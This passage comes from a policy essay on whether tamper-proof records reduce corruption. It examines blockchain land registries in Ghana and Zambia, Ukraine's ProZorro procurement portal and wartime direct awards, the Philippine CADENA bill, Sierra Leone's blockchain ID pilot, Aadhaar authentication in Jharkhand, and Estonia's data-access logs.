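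Ownership is a larger obstacle than mapping. Chiefs, families and the descendants of first settlers hold about 80 to 90% of the undeveloped land under largely unwritten customary rules. Several people may have rights in the same plot, and relatives may disagree about which of them can sell it. The law does not require anyone to register. Local offices are supposed to help document customary land, but 62 of the 108 are inactive. Somebody would need to settle these disputes before a system could store one undisputed owner per parcel.

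In *Opportunism and the limits of blockchain as urban land governance*, Kavaarpuo, Ameyaw and colleagues (2026) asked whether a blockchain would protect buyers in this market better than the existing arrangements. The four researchers had all bought family land, in Accra, Kumasi, Sunyani and Wa, and had kept notes. They listed the ways buyers get cheated and scored custom alone, custom combined with state registration, and a blockchain against each one, from 0 for ineffective to 2 for effective.

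The blockchain scored better on four of the eight risks that arise before a sale, such as a seller misrepresenting who owns the land, but on only one of the seven that arise afterwards. The researchers based the scores on their own judgement and were rating a hypothetical blockchain, so the scores deserve less weight than the cases behind them.

In Wa, one of the researchers bought and registered land, and then other members of the seller's family sold it to somebody else, who started to build. The deed was genuine and had not been tampered with. The researcher kept the land because the police intervened on the basis of the deed, at a cost, and because the researcher paid off the relatives with half the original price. A tamper-proof deed would not have made this any cheaper, because the deed was already intact and the researcher lacked someone to enforce it at a reasonable price.

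The researchers discuss a Supreme Court case in which the register was in worse condition. Two official searches on a disputed plot returned the names of fourteen different sellers between 1984 and 2014. If the registry had hashed every entry, it would have preserved all fourteen names.

Most of the official misconduct in the study involved no false entries. The researchers waited one to two years for their deeds, and small payments "for water, lunch or fuel" accompanied the process. According to a 2022 United Nations survey that they cite, Ghanaians most often pay bribes to speed up or finish an administrative procedure. An official who delays a file until somebody pays has not altered any record. A signed and dated receipt would document the delay, but the applicant already knows about it and needs somebody who can make the official explain it. Georgia's legal fee for fast service targeted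 this kind of bribe directly, without any new way of keeping records.

Kavaarpuo and colleagues think that enthusiasm for blockchain land registries rests on a "category error". The key to a digital coin gives its holder control of the coin, but a token for a plot doesn't stop a stranger from building a wall on the land. They also argue that a blockchain registry would first need clean land data, settled boundaries and working customary offices, and that if Ghana had all these, it would have much less reason to use a blockchain. The second argument is strong for Ghana but would not apply to a country with good data and a dishonest registrar.

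No blockchain register replaced the existing one, so buyers had nothing new to read and no official faced a charge because of a blockchain record. The researchers wrote that they would be reluctant to buy land without access to a third party who could enforce the deal.

### Zambia and the titles that come first

The Oakland Institute objects that an accurate land register may be a greater threat to people who hold land under custom than a corrupted one. If the state has already given a family's land to somebody else, a tamper-proof register will preserve that decision. The institute's main example is Zambia.

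At independence in 1964, 94% of Zambia was under customary tenure. In the 1990s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund made land privatisation a condition of restructuring the country's debt. Conversions of customary land to leasehold increased, and the customary share has since fallen below 60%. The institute describes investors and local elites gaining as villagers lost their land and the use of common resources.

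The blockchain came later, in 2018, when the government signed an agreement with Medici Land Governance, a subsidiary of Byrne's Overstock. Medici issued 50,000 titles as a proof of concept, and a second agreement, with the city council of Lusaka, the capital, provided for at least 250,000 more. The company expected a share of the extra tax revenue. Byrne told investors that unclear land ownership kept mining firms from reaching "trillions of dollars in value in global mineral reserves."

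The Oakland Institute campaigns against land privatisation, and its evidence does not show that the blockchain dispossessed anybody. Most of the loss it describes followed from changes in the law, some made two decades before the company issued its titles. Many residents of Lusaka may well have wanted a title and been glad to get one. The objection is that if a state records titles before it hears rival claims, it records the outcome of a dispute that some people never knew they were in. New America, which favoured blockchain registries, similarly warned that badly done formalisation can "calcify inequities and seed conflict".

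Legal rules do more than hashes to make a loss of land permanent. A hash chain does not prevent a court from ordering a new entry that returns the land. But Graglia and Mellon consider whether blockchain registries would work best under the Torrens system, in which the state guarantees the title shown on its certificate and claims based on long possession do not count. A family that had farmed a field for generations without papers would then have no claim, however well the register preserved past entries.

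Someone with one of the new Zambian titles can at least point to an entry, but a villager whose land the state converted earlier has no entry to check. Outsiders also had difficulty seeing the terms of the business. When the Oakland Institute asked the World Bank about the bank's agreement with Medici, which covered pilots in other countries, the bank's information office replied that it was "unable to fulfill" the request. The institute does not report any official being held to account because of the Zambian records. It listed the project as large-scale and still in progress in 2020.

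A blockchain could also record people's land claims before the state decides who owns what. ChromaWay and Cadasta, a land rights organisation, tested this in a proof of concept that collected claims in a refugee setting, under the guidance of a UN Women programme. Such a register would preserve a villager's objection along with the investor's lease, so that a court could weigh both. Somebody would still have to collect the objections, and a court would have to be willing to hear them.

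## Did online procurement portals curb corruption?

Governments use online procurement portals to announce what they want to buy, collect offers from suppliers and report which one they chose. Reformers had much the same hopes for portals as for blockchain land registries. But most portals are ordinary public databases that the state bodies running them could edit. Portals make records easier to read but do little to make them harder to alter, so their results show what reading the records can achieve.

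These portals lack hashes, but outsiders can still detect changes if they can download the whole database. Anyone who saved last month's copy can compare it with today's, just as a landowner can compare an old root hash with a new one. An ordinary download is unsigned, so it is weaker evidence than a signed root hash, but it may still be enough to embarrass an official who deletes a contract.

### What buyers publish at each stage

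Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Open Contracting* (2022) divides a public purchase into five stages: planning, initiation, award, contract and implementation. For a new school roof, the records and their uses might look like this:

| Stage | What the buyer publishes | What a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planned purchase and its estimated cost | The school replaced the same roof two years ago |
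| Initiation | The call for offers, the requirements and the deadline | Only one local firm can meet the requirements |
| Award | The offers, their evaluation and the winner | The school rejected the cheapest firm over a missing form |
| Contract | The signed contract and its prices | The tiles cost twice what shops charge |
| Implementation | Changes, payments and completion | The price went up a week after signing |

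Ordinary readers can spot some problems in procurement records, while others probably take a specialist. Few governments publish the full record of a contract, from planning to implementation. According to the Open Government Partnership (2023), an alliance of governments and civil society groups, complete information is openly available on less than 3% of the money that governments spend on contracts. Ukraine publishes unusually detailed records. Its anti-corruption agency, the NACP, lists plans, tender documents, evaluations, contracts, prices, appeals and implementation as public, free and machine-readable.

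### ProZorro's auction

Public procurement accounts for about 15% of Ukraine's GDP. The country's portal, ProZorro, began as a pilot in February 2015, a year after the Maidan protests brought down the previous government. Central ministries and state-owned companies started using it in April 2016, and every public buyer had to use it from August 2016. *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder, 2019) puts the portal's cost up to 2017 at roughly €4.7 million.

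Its main innovation was the auction. Suppose the school estimates the roof at 1,000,000 hryvnia, and three firms submit sealed offers of 980,000, 950,000 and 900,000 through private websites connected to the central database. The system then holds a three-round online auction. In each round, the firms take turns from the highest price to the lowest, and each can cut its price or keep it. If the bidding ends with the third firm at 870,000 and the second at 880,000, the school checks the third firm's documents and signs with that firm if they are in order. Otherwise, it disqualifies the third firm and turns to the second.

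This leaves a corrupt buyer little room to cheat during the auction. To help a favoured firm, the buyer has to write requirements beforehand that rivals cannot meet, or find fault with the rivals' documents afterwards. Both leave traces on the portal. The buyer can also avoid the auction with a direct award, a contract given to a chosen supplier without competition.

The share of procurement money awarded competitively rose from 24.5% in 2015 to 70.3% in 2017. Kovalchuk and colleagues take these figures from a monitoring report by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that helps governments publish contract data. Much of the rise probably happened because the law made the auction the default. The figures also cover different contracts. The 2015 figure includes only those above a legal threshold, because buyers did not have to record smaller ones, while most of the contracts behind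 the 2017 figure were small. If buyers in 2015 mostly gave small contracts to suppliers of their choice, the true 2015 share was below 24.5%, but no records exist to check this.

### What the Ukrainian study could measure

Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder published their study through the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Because the old records covered only large contracts, they asked whether the reform had improved large tenders that were already competitive. They expected transparency to have the smallest effect there.

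Even the old records of large contracts were hard to use. The previous system had put them online, but often as documents that computers couldn't easily read, some of them scans. The researchers could extract the number of bidders for 28,300 of about 33,700 tenders from March 2015 onwards. A citizen who wanted to know how often a ministry bought from the same firm could look up one contract at a time, but would have needed a programmer to check them all.

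The researchers planned to compare contracts announced just before ProZorro became compulsory with those announced just after. If the two groups were otherwise alike, any sudden difference would be the effect of the reform. But buyers announced an unusual number of contracts right before their deadline and few right after it, so the groups were not alike. Some buyers may have rushed contracts through or split them to stay below the threshold. Disruption from the change of systems could also explain the drop afterwards.

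The researchers therefore compared about 52,000 tenders under ProZorro with about 25,000 earlier ones. They used regressions to allow for the size of the contract, the buyer, the type of goods and the general trend over time. They had no group of buyers who stayed on the old system and could show what would have happened without the reform. The averages were:

| Outcome | Before ProZorro | Under ProZorro | Complication |
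|---|---|---|---|
| Bids per tender | 2.79 | 2.74 | No clear difference after allowing for buyer and type of goods |
| Gap between estimate and final price | 9.4% | 12.7% | The new law banned contracts above the estimate |
| Days from tender to contract | 49.1 | 44.7 | The new law also tightened time limits |
| Different winners per buyer | 5.1 | 7.8 | Buyers also held more tenders each |

The gap between the estimate and the contract price looks most like money saved. In the regressions, it grew by 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points under ProZorro. But when Kovalchuk and colleagues kept only contracts that came in below the estimate in both periods, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Buyers also write the estimates. If the school pays 870,000 for its roof, the saving is 13% with an estimate of 1,000,000 and nearly 21% with an estimate of 1,100,000.

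The paper's abstract mentions some evidence of more bidders, but Charles Kenny, one of the three researchers, wrote in the Center for Global Development's *Measuring the Impact of Open Contracting* (2019) that the reforms were not associated with more firms bidding. He added that the team could not separate the portal's effect from that of the legal changes. He regretted that they couldn't evaluate the rise in competition from 25% to 70%, which he thought had probably mattered a good deal. His view of that rise seems right to me as a reading of the numbers, but it rests on other research about competition, and the study did not measure bribery directly. A larger gap between estimate and price could mean less corruption or more generous estimates.

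### Who read ProZorro

Ukraine has better data than most countries on who uses its portal, but most people who could have read the records left no sign of doing so. Open Contracting Partnership's *Learning insights* reports that the public monitoring site DoZorro had more than 133,000 visitors between November 2016 and the end of 2017, and that they submitted 14,000 pieces of feedback. Ukrainian buyers ran over a million procedures a year, so the site received little more than one comment per hundred procedures.

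Few officials were reading the records either. There were about 27,000 public buyers to watch, but only 61 supervisory institutions and 21 local administrations opened accounts on ProZorro's analysis tool for professionals. The Open Contracting Partnership knew of seven institutions that had drastically changed how they monitored purchases.

DoZorro's network did much of the regular reading. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International Ukraine (2023) runs the site and coordinates civil society groups that monitor tenders and report violations to supervisory and law enforcement bodies. The OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, reports that DoZorro developed 40 risk indicators to help choose which tenders to check, an early form of automated screening.

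In six months of 2017, 22 groups found more than 5,000 suspicious cases. When the Open Contracting Partnership counted them, about half had been resolved, and in over 1,200 of those the buyer had corrected or cancelled the tender (the count does not separate the two). The authorities had also issued 79 sanctions and 22 criminal charges. By then, about one in four suspicious cases had led to a changed tender, and there had been about one criminal charge for every 230 cases.

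Changing one tender in four is a substantial achievement for volunteers and small organisations. If the school drops a requirement that only one roofer could meet, the public avoids overspending. But the official who wrote the requirement has lost only that attempt and can try a subtler one next time. In Bovens's terms, DoZorro can ask questions but depends on another body to impose consequences.

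Later prosecution figures show cases slowing down during investigation. Transparency International Ukraine followed 41 criminal proceedings that law enforcement opened in 2023 after DoZorro's appeals, all but one over inflated prices. By spring 2024, two had gone to court, investigators had closed five after finding no crime, and 34 were still under investigation. Procurement cases can take years, so some of the 34 may have reached court since.

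Prosecutors at least became more active. New criminal proceedings over procurement rose nationwide from 343 in 2021 to 779 in 2023, and the number that reached court rose from about 100 a year to about 180. Nobody knows how many ended in a conviction, because the state records sentences by article of the criminal code and has no category for procurement.

Some buyers also appear to ignore the auditors. Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025* recommends that the State Audit Service track more accurately whether buyers fix the violations it finds, and that the government "make accountability more certain".

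The watchdogs also need money. American and British aid paid for the work on criminal proceedings, and the European Union funded the 2025 review. The United States has since cut its aid agency, USAID, and the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) wrote that many of its partners and projects had relied on USAID funding. A database can stay online for years on a modest budget, even when there is no longer money to pay the people who read it.

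### Publishing before the award or after it

Evidence from other countries suggests that the timing of publication matters. *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (2020), by Monika Bauhr and colleagues, examined more than 3.5 million European government contracts from 2006 to 2015. More transparency was associated with lower corruption risk, which researchers infer from warning signs such as a tender with only one bidder. Most of the effect came from information that buyers published before the award, such as the call for offers and its conditions, rather than afterwards.

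This is probably because early readers can still act. A roofer who sees the call in time can bid or complain that the requirements favour a rival, whereas a citizen who finds the signed contract a year later has to persuade a prosecutor or a newspaper. The finding is a correlation, though, and buyers who publish more in advance may be more honest in other ways. Europe also has stronger courts and auditors than most of the countries that adopt its procurement systems.

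Firms' own reports of bribery are consistent with this. Stephen Knack and two colleagues combined business surveys from 88 countries with a measure of procurement transparency that included whether buyers must justify exceptions to competition. According to a summary by Kovalchuk and colleagues, more firms took part in public procurement in the transparent systems, and firms there reported paying lower bribes to procurement officials. Reported bribes measure corruption more directly than savings do, but countries with open procurement differ from the others in many ways that a survey can't fully capture.

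Lewis-Faupel, Neggers, Olken and Pande used a stronger design in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2014). India and Indonesia introduced electronic procurement region by region, so the researchers could compare road contracts in regions that had already switched with those in regions that had not. For India, they controlled for fixed differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and each road's length and estimated cost. They also checked whether the states that switched early were already following different trends before the switch.

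Kovalchuk and colleagues report that prices did not fall, but competition became more diverse and the quality of the results improved. A better road at the same price is a gain for the public, since a contractor can steal by laying less asphalt than the contract specifies, and a government that looked only at prices would have missed that gain. It is unclear from the study whether quality improved because corruption fell or because more competent firms won the work. Electronic procurement also let firms obtain documents and submit offers without going through a local official, so the improvement may have had little to do with people reading the published information.

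### Why losing bidders matter

A firm that wanted the contract is often the best-placed reader of a tender. It knows what a roof should cost and can tell an ordinary requirement from one that describes a rival's product. It has already read the documents to bid, so checking the result takes little extra effort. Unlike a volunteer, it also has money at stake.

Firms in Ukraine can take complaints to the Antimonopoly Committee, which the procurement law names as the review body, according to the Ministry of Economy's translation. They filed about 10,500 complaints in 2024, and 70.1% of these, more than 7,000, succeeded, according to Transparency International Ukraine. DoZorro's groups got 1,200 tenders changed in six months of 2017, and a much smaller share of their flags succeeded. The years and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but a firm can expect a ruling on its complaint,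 while a volunteer often has to hope that the buyer will respond.

Bidders have weaknesses as readers of procurement records. A firm that depends on public contracts may hesitate to antagonise its main customer. Firms that take turns winning have no reason to complain about each other. A firm whose complaint succeeds usually gets another chance at the contract, and has no particular interest in whether the official involved keeps the job.

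Some coal buyers on ProZorro Market evidently thought they could keep treating suppliers unfairly, even though every supplier who lost this way knew about it. ProZorro Market is an electronic catalogue through which buyers can request price offers in a simplified procedure. Transparency International Ukraine's *Discrimination in coal procurement on Prozorro Market* examined a sample of coal purchases in which buyers had set unlawful requirements and disqualified bidders. It found that the winning offers were on average nearly 40% more expensive than the cheapest rejected ones. Some draft contracts also gave the winning firm a short deadline for submitting documents and treated any delay as a refusal to sign.

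### Direct awards in wartime

Direct awards have no losing bidders, and they became far easier to use after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine had good reasons to buy quickly and to keep some purchases secret from the enemy, but secrecy also hid bad prices. In January 2023 the journalist Yurii Nikolov revealed in the weekly ZN.UA that a Defence Ministry food contract priced eggs at 17 hryvnia each, when shops in Kyiv charged about 7. The ministry called the price a technical error. A deputy minister resigned, and parliament soon required the ministry to publish more of its prices. The contract was not on the portal, so its exposure depended on a journalist with sources.

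For civilian buyers, the main change was to the rules on exceptions to open tendering. Before the invasion, a buyer who wanted to avoid an open tender usually had to use a negotiated procedure, which allowed complaints and required consulting several suppliers where possible. Resolution 1178, a wartime government decree, replaced this procedure with direct awards, and buyers only have to report the outcome in the system. The government has amended the decree's list of permitted grounds for direct awards 18 times.

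In *Billions Outside Prozorro* (March 2026), Transparency International Ukraine counted 257,000 direct awards above the legal threshold, signed from 30 July 2024 to 30 September 2025. They were worth 401.7 billion hryvnia (nearly $10 billion) and made up about 6% of all contracts and nearly 28% of total contract value.

The headline figure exaggerates the problem. Some 43% of the money was for gas that the state company Naftogaz sold within its own group, sales it has had to report since 2023. Direct awards made up around 18% of the remaining value, which is still 228 billion hryvnia in 14 months. Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement without the hype* puts spending through the old negotiated procedure at over 145 billion in the last year before the invasion. Inflation and the needs of the war account for some of the increase.

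About 70% of the money outside the gas group was awarded on grounds that would once have required the negotiated procedure. Many of these awards were probably unavoidable. The most common ground after gas was a lack of competition for technical reasons, and roughly half of that money went to registered natural monopolies, which buyers have to use anyway. Awards for "urgent need" look less convincing. Their number rises by about 50% between September and December, which suggests that buyers invoke urgency to use up their budgets before the year ends.

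If an open tender attracts no offers, a buyer may sign a direct contract on the same terms. But the system publishes only the contract, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the chosen firm had to supply the certificates that the buyer demanded in the failed tender. That comparison would show whether the buyer meant the tender to fail.

Since July 2024, buyers have had to state the ground for each direct award electronically, which is why the researchers could count them. They found the wrong ground entered for four gas purchases, worth a total of 82.8 billion hryvnia, and corrected the entries using the attached justifications. Some regional legal aid centres made large numbers of small direct awards without stating any ground. A tamper-proof version of ProZorro would have kept both the wrong entries and the blanks, leaving the analysts with the same work.

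The European Commission has urged Ukraine to cut the list of grounds to a minimum. Because Ukraine wants to join the European Union, the Commission has more leverage over the government than any domestic watchdog. Transparency International Ukraine recommends reinstating the negotiated procedure, which would restore rival firms' right to complain.

### The Philippine plan for a budget blockchain

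The Philippines may try to combine an open portal with a tamper-proof record. In 2025 a scandal broke over contractors who allegedly took public money for flood defences that were substandard or did not exist. Senator Bam Aquino proposed putting the national budget on a blockchain. An early version of his proposal, the Philippine National Budget Blockchain Act, came before a Senate committee in October 2025 (Santos, 2025). Its successor is the Citizen Access and Disclosure of Expenditures for National Accountability (CADENA) Act.

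The Senate passed the bill 17–0 on 15 December 2025. It would require all government agencies to upload and maintain contracts, project costs, bills of materials and procurement records on a public platform, according to Manila Bulletin's *Senate approves bill allowing blockchain for budget records* (2025). Officials who withhold documents or upload fraudulent ones could face administrative and criminal penalties. Aquino linked the bill's passage to public anger over corruption, as Daily Tribune's *Senate okays CADENA blockchain budget bill* (2025) also reported.

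The blockchain is probably the least important part of the bill. If a contractor and an engineer certify a flood wall that nobody built, the blockchain will preserve the false certificate. The bill of materials could do more good, because people who live beside the river can see whether the wall exists and roughly how long it is. They know things an auditor in Manila doesn't, and they have a strong motive to check because their houses flood. The blockchain would help them later if the agency tried to replace the certificate with a more modest one. They would still need an investigator to pursue their complaint and a prosecutor to use the penalties.

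Aquino's bill has stalled in the House of Representatives, where a committee was still merging 29 similar bills into one in June 2026 (Quismorio, 2026, *Solon bent on helping House catch up with Senate on CADENA bill*). In August, storms and monsoon rains flooded Manila and much of Luzon, killing at least 19 people and reviving questions about the billions of pesos spent on flood control. Aquino again urged the House to act (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *Bam Aquino presses House to pass CADENA Act after deadly floods*).

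Later that month, the government dropped the bill when it shortened its list of priorities for the next 12 months. At a hearing on 27 August, Aquino asked the economic planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, whether he opposed it. Balisacan answered that the bill was still on a longer list and that government and congressional leaders had cut the short one down to the most critical measures, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Bam Aquino questions removal of Cadena Act from priority bills* (2026). Three days later, the Daily Tribune editorial *Curiouser and curiouser* (2026) cited the delay as a reason to question the reforms planned for the 2027 budget. The House does not appear to have voted on the bill since.

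## Did digital ID records let people challenge the state?

Digital ID systems mostly hold records about ordinary people, and officials are the main readers, whereas land registers and procurement portals record officials' decisions. But an ID system can also record who requested each identity check, which people could use to scrutinize the requester.

An ID system therefore keeps two records. The *credential* is the state's statement that a person with this name, birth date and fingerprint has this number. A bank clerk relies on it when opening an account. The *access log* records who asked about whom, when, and what answer came back, so a police officer who looks up an ex-wife's address leaves an entry in it.

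Someone with a grievance against the state usually needs the log, because her credential proves who she is but not who opened her file or why a shop turned her away. If only the ID authority can read the log, she has to ask for evidence from the body she may be complaining about.

### Sierra Leone's first blockchain ID

In 2015 only 5% of Sierra Leoneans were in a national identity register, according to Kiva, a San Francisco non-profit that lets people lend small sums to poor borrowers. A registration drive between March and June 2017 added more than 5 million people. On 21 August 2019 the government launched a platform, built with Kiva, that would let banks check customers against this register. *In Sierra Leone, new Kiva Protocol uses blockchain to benefit unbanked* (Cheney, 2019) reported that the government called it Africa's first blockchain-based, decentralised digital identity system.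 Rippleworks, a private foundation, gave $5 million, and its chief executive praised the "tamper-proof environment". In an application published by MIT Solve as *Kiva Protocol*, Kiva promised people "complete control" over their identity data.

A check at a bank went roughly like this:

1. The customer gives her national ID number and puts her thumb on a reader.
2. A matching service compares the print with the one that the National Civil Registration Authority collected when she registered.
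3. Her digital wallet, a file that holds her credential, releases the credential to the bank.
4. The bank's software confirms that the authority signed it.

The blockchain mattered only in the last step. It held a public registry of identifiers, according to *e-KYC use cases in digital financial services*, a report from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Names and fingerprints were stored elsewhere. The blockchain ran on Hyperledger Indy, and anyone who can read an Indy ledger can verify an issuer's signatures (Abramson et al., 2021, *Evaluating Trust Assurance*). A bank could therefore be confident that a credential was genuine.

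The ledger did much less for the customer. According to the ITU report, a ledger can keep an audit trail "where needed", so a country could run a tamper-proof ID ledger without recording who checked whose identity. It is unclear whether Sierra Leone's ledger ever recorded checks. Kiva designed the wallets for people without phones as well, so most wallets were probably stored on the platform's own computers. A customer who wanted to see her wallet's history would have had to ask the operator.

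Kiva had issued 3.6 million wallets by January 2020, and in February it started a pilot with one small lender, Marampa Community Bank. The time to verify a customer and open an account fell from over four hours to about five minutes. In March the pandemic forced Kiva's staff to leave the country. The partners then amended their data agreement so that identity data could move more easily between the registration authority, the platform and the government's technology directorate, to help with the Covid-19 response. That may have been sensible in an emergency, but a citizen would want to see this sort of new use in a log and be able to ask somebody about it.

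The original agreement expired in September 2020. Kiva later announced that it would wind down the whole protocol by 30 June 2022 because long timelines and pandemic delays had pushed the project beyond Kiva's capacity. The open-source code stayed available.

In its account of the project, Kiva lists wallets, training materials and faster checks, but no inquiry into misuse. The live pilot had run for only weeks, so there may have been little to investigate. Michael Cooper, a blockchain specialist whom Cheney interviewed at the launch, had doubted that Kiva had the feedback loops to learn what was working. User complaints would have provided some of that feedback.

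Sierra Leone's national ID system now runs on MOSIP, open-source identity software that governments can adapt (Mayhew 2026, *Sierra Leone consults private sector on trusted digital ID framework*). Sierra Leoneans need an ID number to open a bank account, enrol in a public school or take a job, according to a registration authority official quoted in Biometric Update's *Sierra Leone reaches 93 percent national ID coverage, 80 percent services digitized*. A wrong entry can now do a person far more harm than it could have during Kiva's pilot. Many people would also struggle to check their own details. The World Bank's *Unlocking opportunity* reports 6.4 million holders of a number but fewer than half a million cards issued as of 2024.

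Entries can be wrong from the start. Chiefs, teachers, employers and document brokers help people enrol and vouch for them. Lambert did fieldwork with some of these intermediaries and argues in *Sierra Leone's digital ID push* (2026) that they leave the system open to manipulation, but that hardly anyone could establish a legal identity without them. So a person challenging a false entry about themselves may well have to confront the local chief responsible for it.

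### What an Aadhaar log contains

India's Aadhaar system has given ID numbers linked to fingerprints and other biometric data to more than 1.24 billion people. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 defines an authentication record as the time of an identity check, the identity of the body that requested it, and the response. Holders have a right to obtain their own records, but the Act bars the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the system, from recording the purpose of a check.

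The ban on logging purposes protects privacy, because such a log would show a billion people's visits to clinics, banks and welfare offices. For the same reason, the Supreme Court in 2018 cut the time the authority could keep the records from five years to six months. Both rules make it harder to use the log to watch citizens, but they also make it less useful for a complaint. A widow whose shop turned her away in January, and who finds a lawyer in August, has no central record to show.

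Until Parliament amended the Act in 2019, only the ID authority could bring a criminal complaint under it, so a holder who found a suspicious entry had to persuade the authority to take the matter to court.

### The Jharkhand experiment

The best evidence on how Aadhaar checks affected poor families comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020), which studied subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. India's public distribution system entitles each member of an eligible household to buy 5 kg of grain a month from a licensed shop at 10 to 20% of the market price. Shopkeepers therefore have an incentive to sell the grain on the open market instead. An estimated 42% of the grain was diverted nationwide in 2011–12.

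The state gave the shops electronic machines and required customers to link an Aadhaar number to their ration card and scan a fingerprint at each purchase. The three economists persuaded the government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts got the machines. They defined leakage as the difference between what the government shipped and what households received, which they measured through four rounds of interviews with a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries. The interviews produced a second record that neither the shops nor the state controlled.

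The state followed the plan closely. After six months, 91% of households in the treated areas reported that their shop was authenticating purchases, against 6% in the others. Leakage barely changed. Beneficiaries spent 17% more on collecting their grain, partly because their wasted trips to the shop doubled. The share who received nothing in a given month rose by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

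The reform did the most harm to households that had not already linked an ID number to their card. These households, which tend to be poorer and less educated than the rest, became 10 percentage points more likely to get no grain, an increase of about half. Areas with poor internet connections did no worse than others, though some critics had feared they would.

The log cannot show this harm. Suppose a labourer with worn fingertips scans a thumb and the machine finds no match. The entry correctly records the time, the body that asked and the answer "no". The shopkeeper has no effective way to override the machine, and the family goes home without rice. If the family had never linked a number, there may be no failed match to log. The head of the ID authority told the Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for government services had failed in 2018, according to The Wire's *In Jharkhand's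 Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable*, though many people presumably succeeded on another attempt. The article also links Aadhaar, directly or indirectly, to some deaths from starvation.

Successful matches could also be misleading, because some beneficiaries gave a fingerprint for more grain than they received. A family of five might scan for its full 25 kg and leave with 20, perhaps because the shopkeeper would otherwise have given them nothing. This false record puts the family in a worse position than the old paper ledger did, since the shopkeeper can use their fingerprint as evidence against them if they complain.

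### When the state read the log

In Jharkhand, the state government did read the log, and it had the power to act on it. In July 2017 it began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and shipped only the additional grain the shop needed. Economists and officials call this reconciliation.

A hypothetical shop receives 1,000 kg a month, the amount its customers are entitled to, and its log shows 900 kg handed over in each of the last eleven months. On paper it has 1,100 kg left, more than a month's supply, so the state ships nothing. If the shopkeeper has already sold the surplus, or it has rotted, the shelves are empty and the customers get nothing that month. The areas that received the machines first had eleven months of such balances, and the others had two.

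| Effect when reconciliation began | Two months of balances | Eleven months of balances |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value the government shipped | 19% | 37% |
| Part of the fall that was reduced leakage | 78% | 66% |
| Part of the fall that beneficiaries lost | 22% | 34% |

Multiplying the first row by the last shows that beneficiaries lost goods worth about 4% of earlier shipments in one group and nearly 13% in the other. In the first month, an additional 1.7 million people received nothing. The state paused the policy after four months because shopkeepers and customers disliked it so much, then brought it back the following year.

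Judged by the five steps from event to consequence, this is close to a success. The records survived, the state read them, and shopkeepers lost some of their illicit income. But the state owned the grain, so it had much more reason to look for missing stock than to notice a hungry household. The shopkeepers could also pass part of the penalty on to people with no say in the matter.

The economists blame most of the harm on how the state managed the change. They estimate that if it had forgiven the old balances, reconciliation could have removed 77% of the earlier leakage without reducing what beneficiaries received. They had found uniformly good results in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric smartcards over several years and let officials override failed matches. Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar's success story deserves a closer look* points out that this programme ran on a separate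 state database and began before Aadhaar existed. Its results are therefore evidence of what biometric checks can do, but not of Aadhaar's effects.

The finding that reconciliation reduced leakage is disputed. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi questioned the evidence for it, and Muralidharan et al. defended their method. Both sides agree on the point that matters most here, that authentication alone harmed beneficiaries. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (2020), Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accept that it caused "pain without gain".

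Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards it believed belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist. The Wire reported that, in a survey by the same team, about 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. Those households needed someone who could reverse a deletion, and a tamper-proof record of it would not have given them that.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed the authority that issues Aadhaar ID numbers in a report that reached Parliament in 2022. The authority had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by late 2019. It held the world's largest collection of failed authentications but had no system for analysing their causes, and its handling of complaints was too disorganised to give a clear picture of them. Individual holders could look up their own failures, but only the authority could have seen a pattern across holders, such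 as elderly labourers in one district failing every month.

### Estonia's punished snoopers

Estonia comes closest to what advocates of such records hope for. On the state portal, a citizen can open the Data Tracker and see which public bodies have used her data. If an entry looks odd, she can complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. According to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian non-profit that advises governments, the standard example is a doctor who opens a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity. The penalty is typically no more than €100.

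Officials have paid such fines for years. In 2012 the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate opened 34 misdemeanour proceedings over illegal use of the population register, and offenders paid between €20 and €400, according to its *Estonian data watchdog worried about misuse of population register* (2013). Six of those punished worked for one bank, and 17 worked in the payment-order department of the Pärnu regional court. In August 2020 a police officer paid €48 for private searches in a police database, one of the smallest fines in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a list of penalties under Europe's data protection law. These sums are small, though a fine can still matter to an employee, and the law firm NJORD warned its clients that employers risk fines too.

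Hashes protect some of these logs. Since 2012 the Estonian state has used a service from Guardtime, an Estonian company, that combines hashes from many government systems and publishes the result in newspapers. The service covers the logs of access to health records, among others.

Hashes protect a log against its administrator, or against a minister who pressures the administrator. Most of the people Estonia has punished probably couldn't have altered the log anyway. A court clerk who looks up an acquaintance can search the register but normally can't edit its log, so an ordinary log kept out of the clerk's reach would have worked just as well to convict.

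The Inspectorate judges whether a search was justified, which a hash cannot do. The log entry looks the same whether the doctor was treating the patient or prying, so somebody has to ask for the reason, decide whether it is good enough and impose any fine. The Inspectorate is also independent enough to punish court staff, and officials can contest its fines in court. Without the Inspectorate, a citizen could still embarrass the doctor, which might be enough in a small town but would worry a ministry much less.

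Even in Estonia, citizens see only what agencies report. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that each database owner must build its own connection to the service. If a ministry has not built one, the citizen's page doesn't show that anything is missing.

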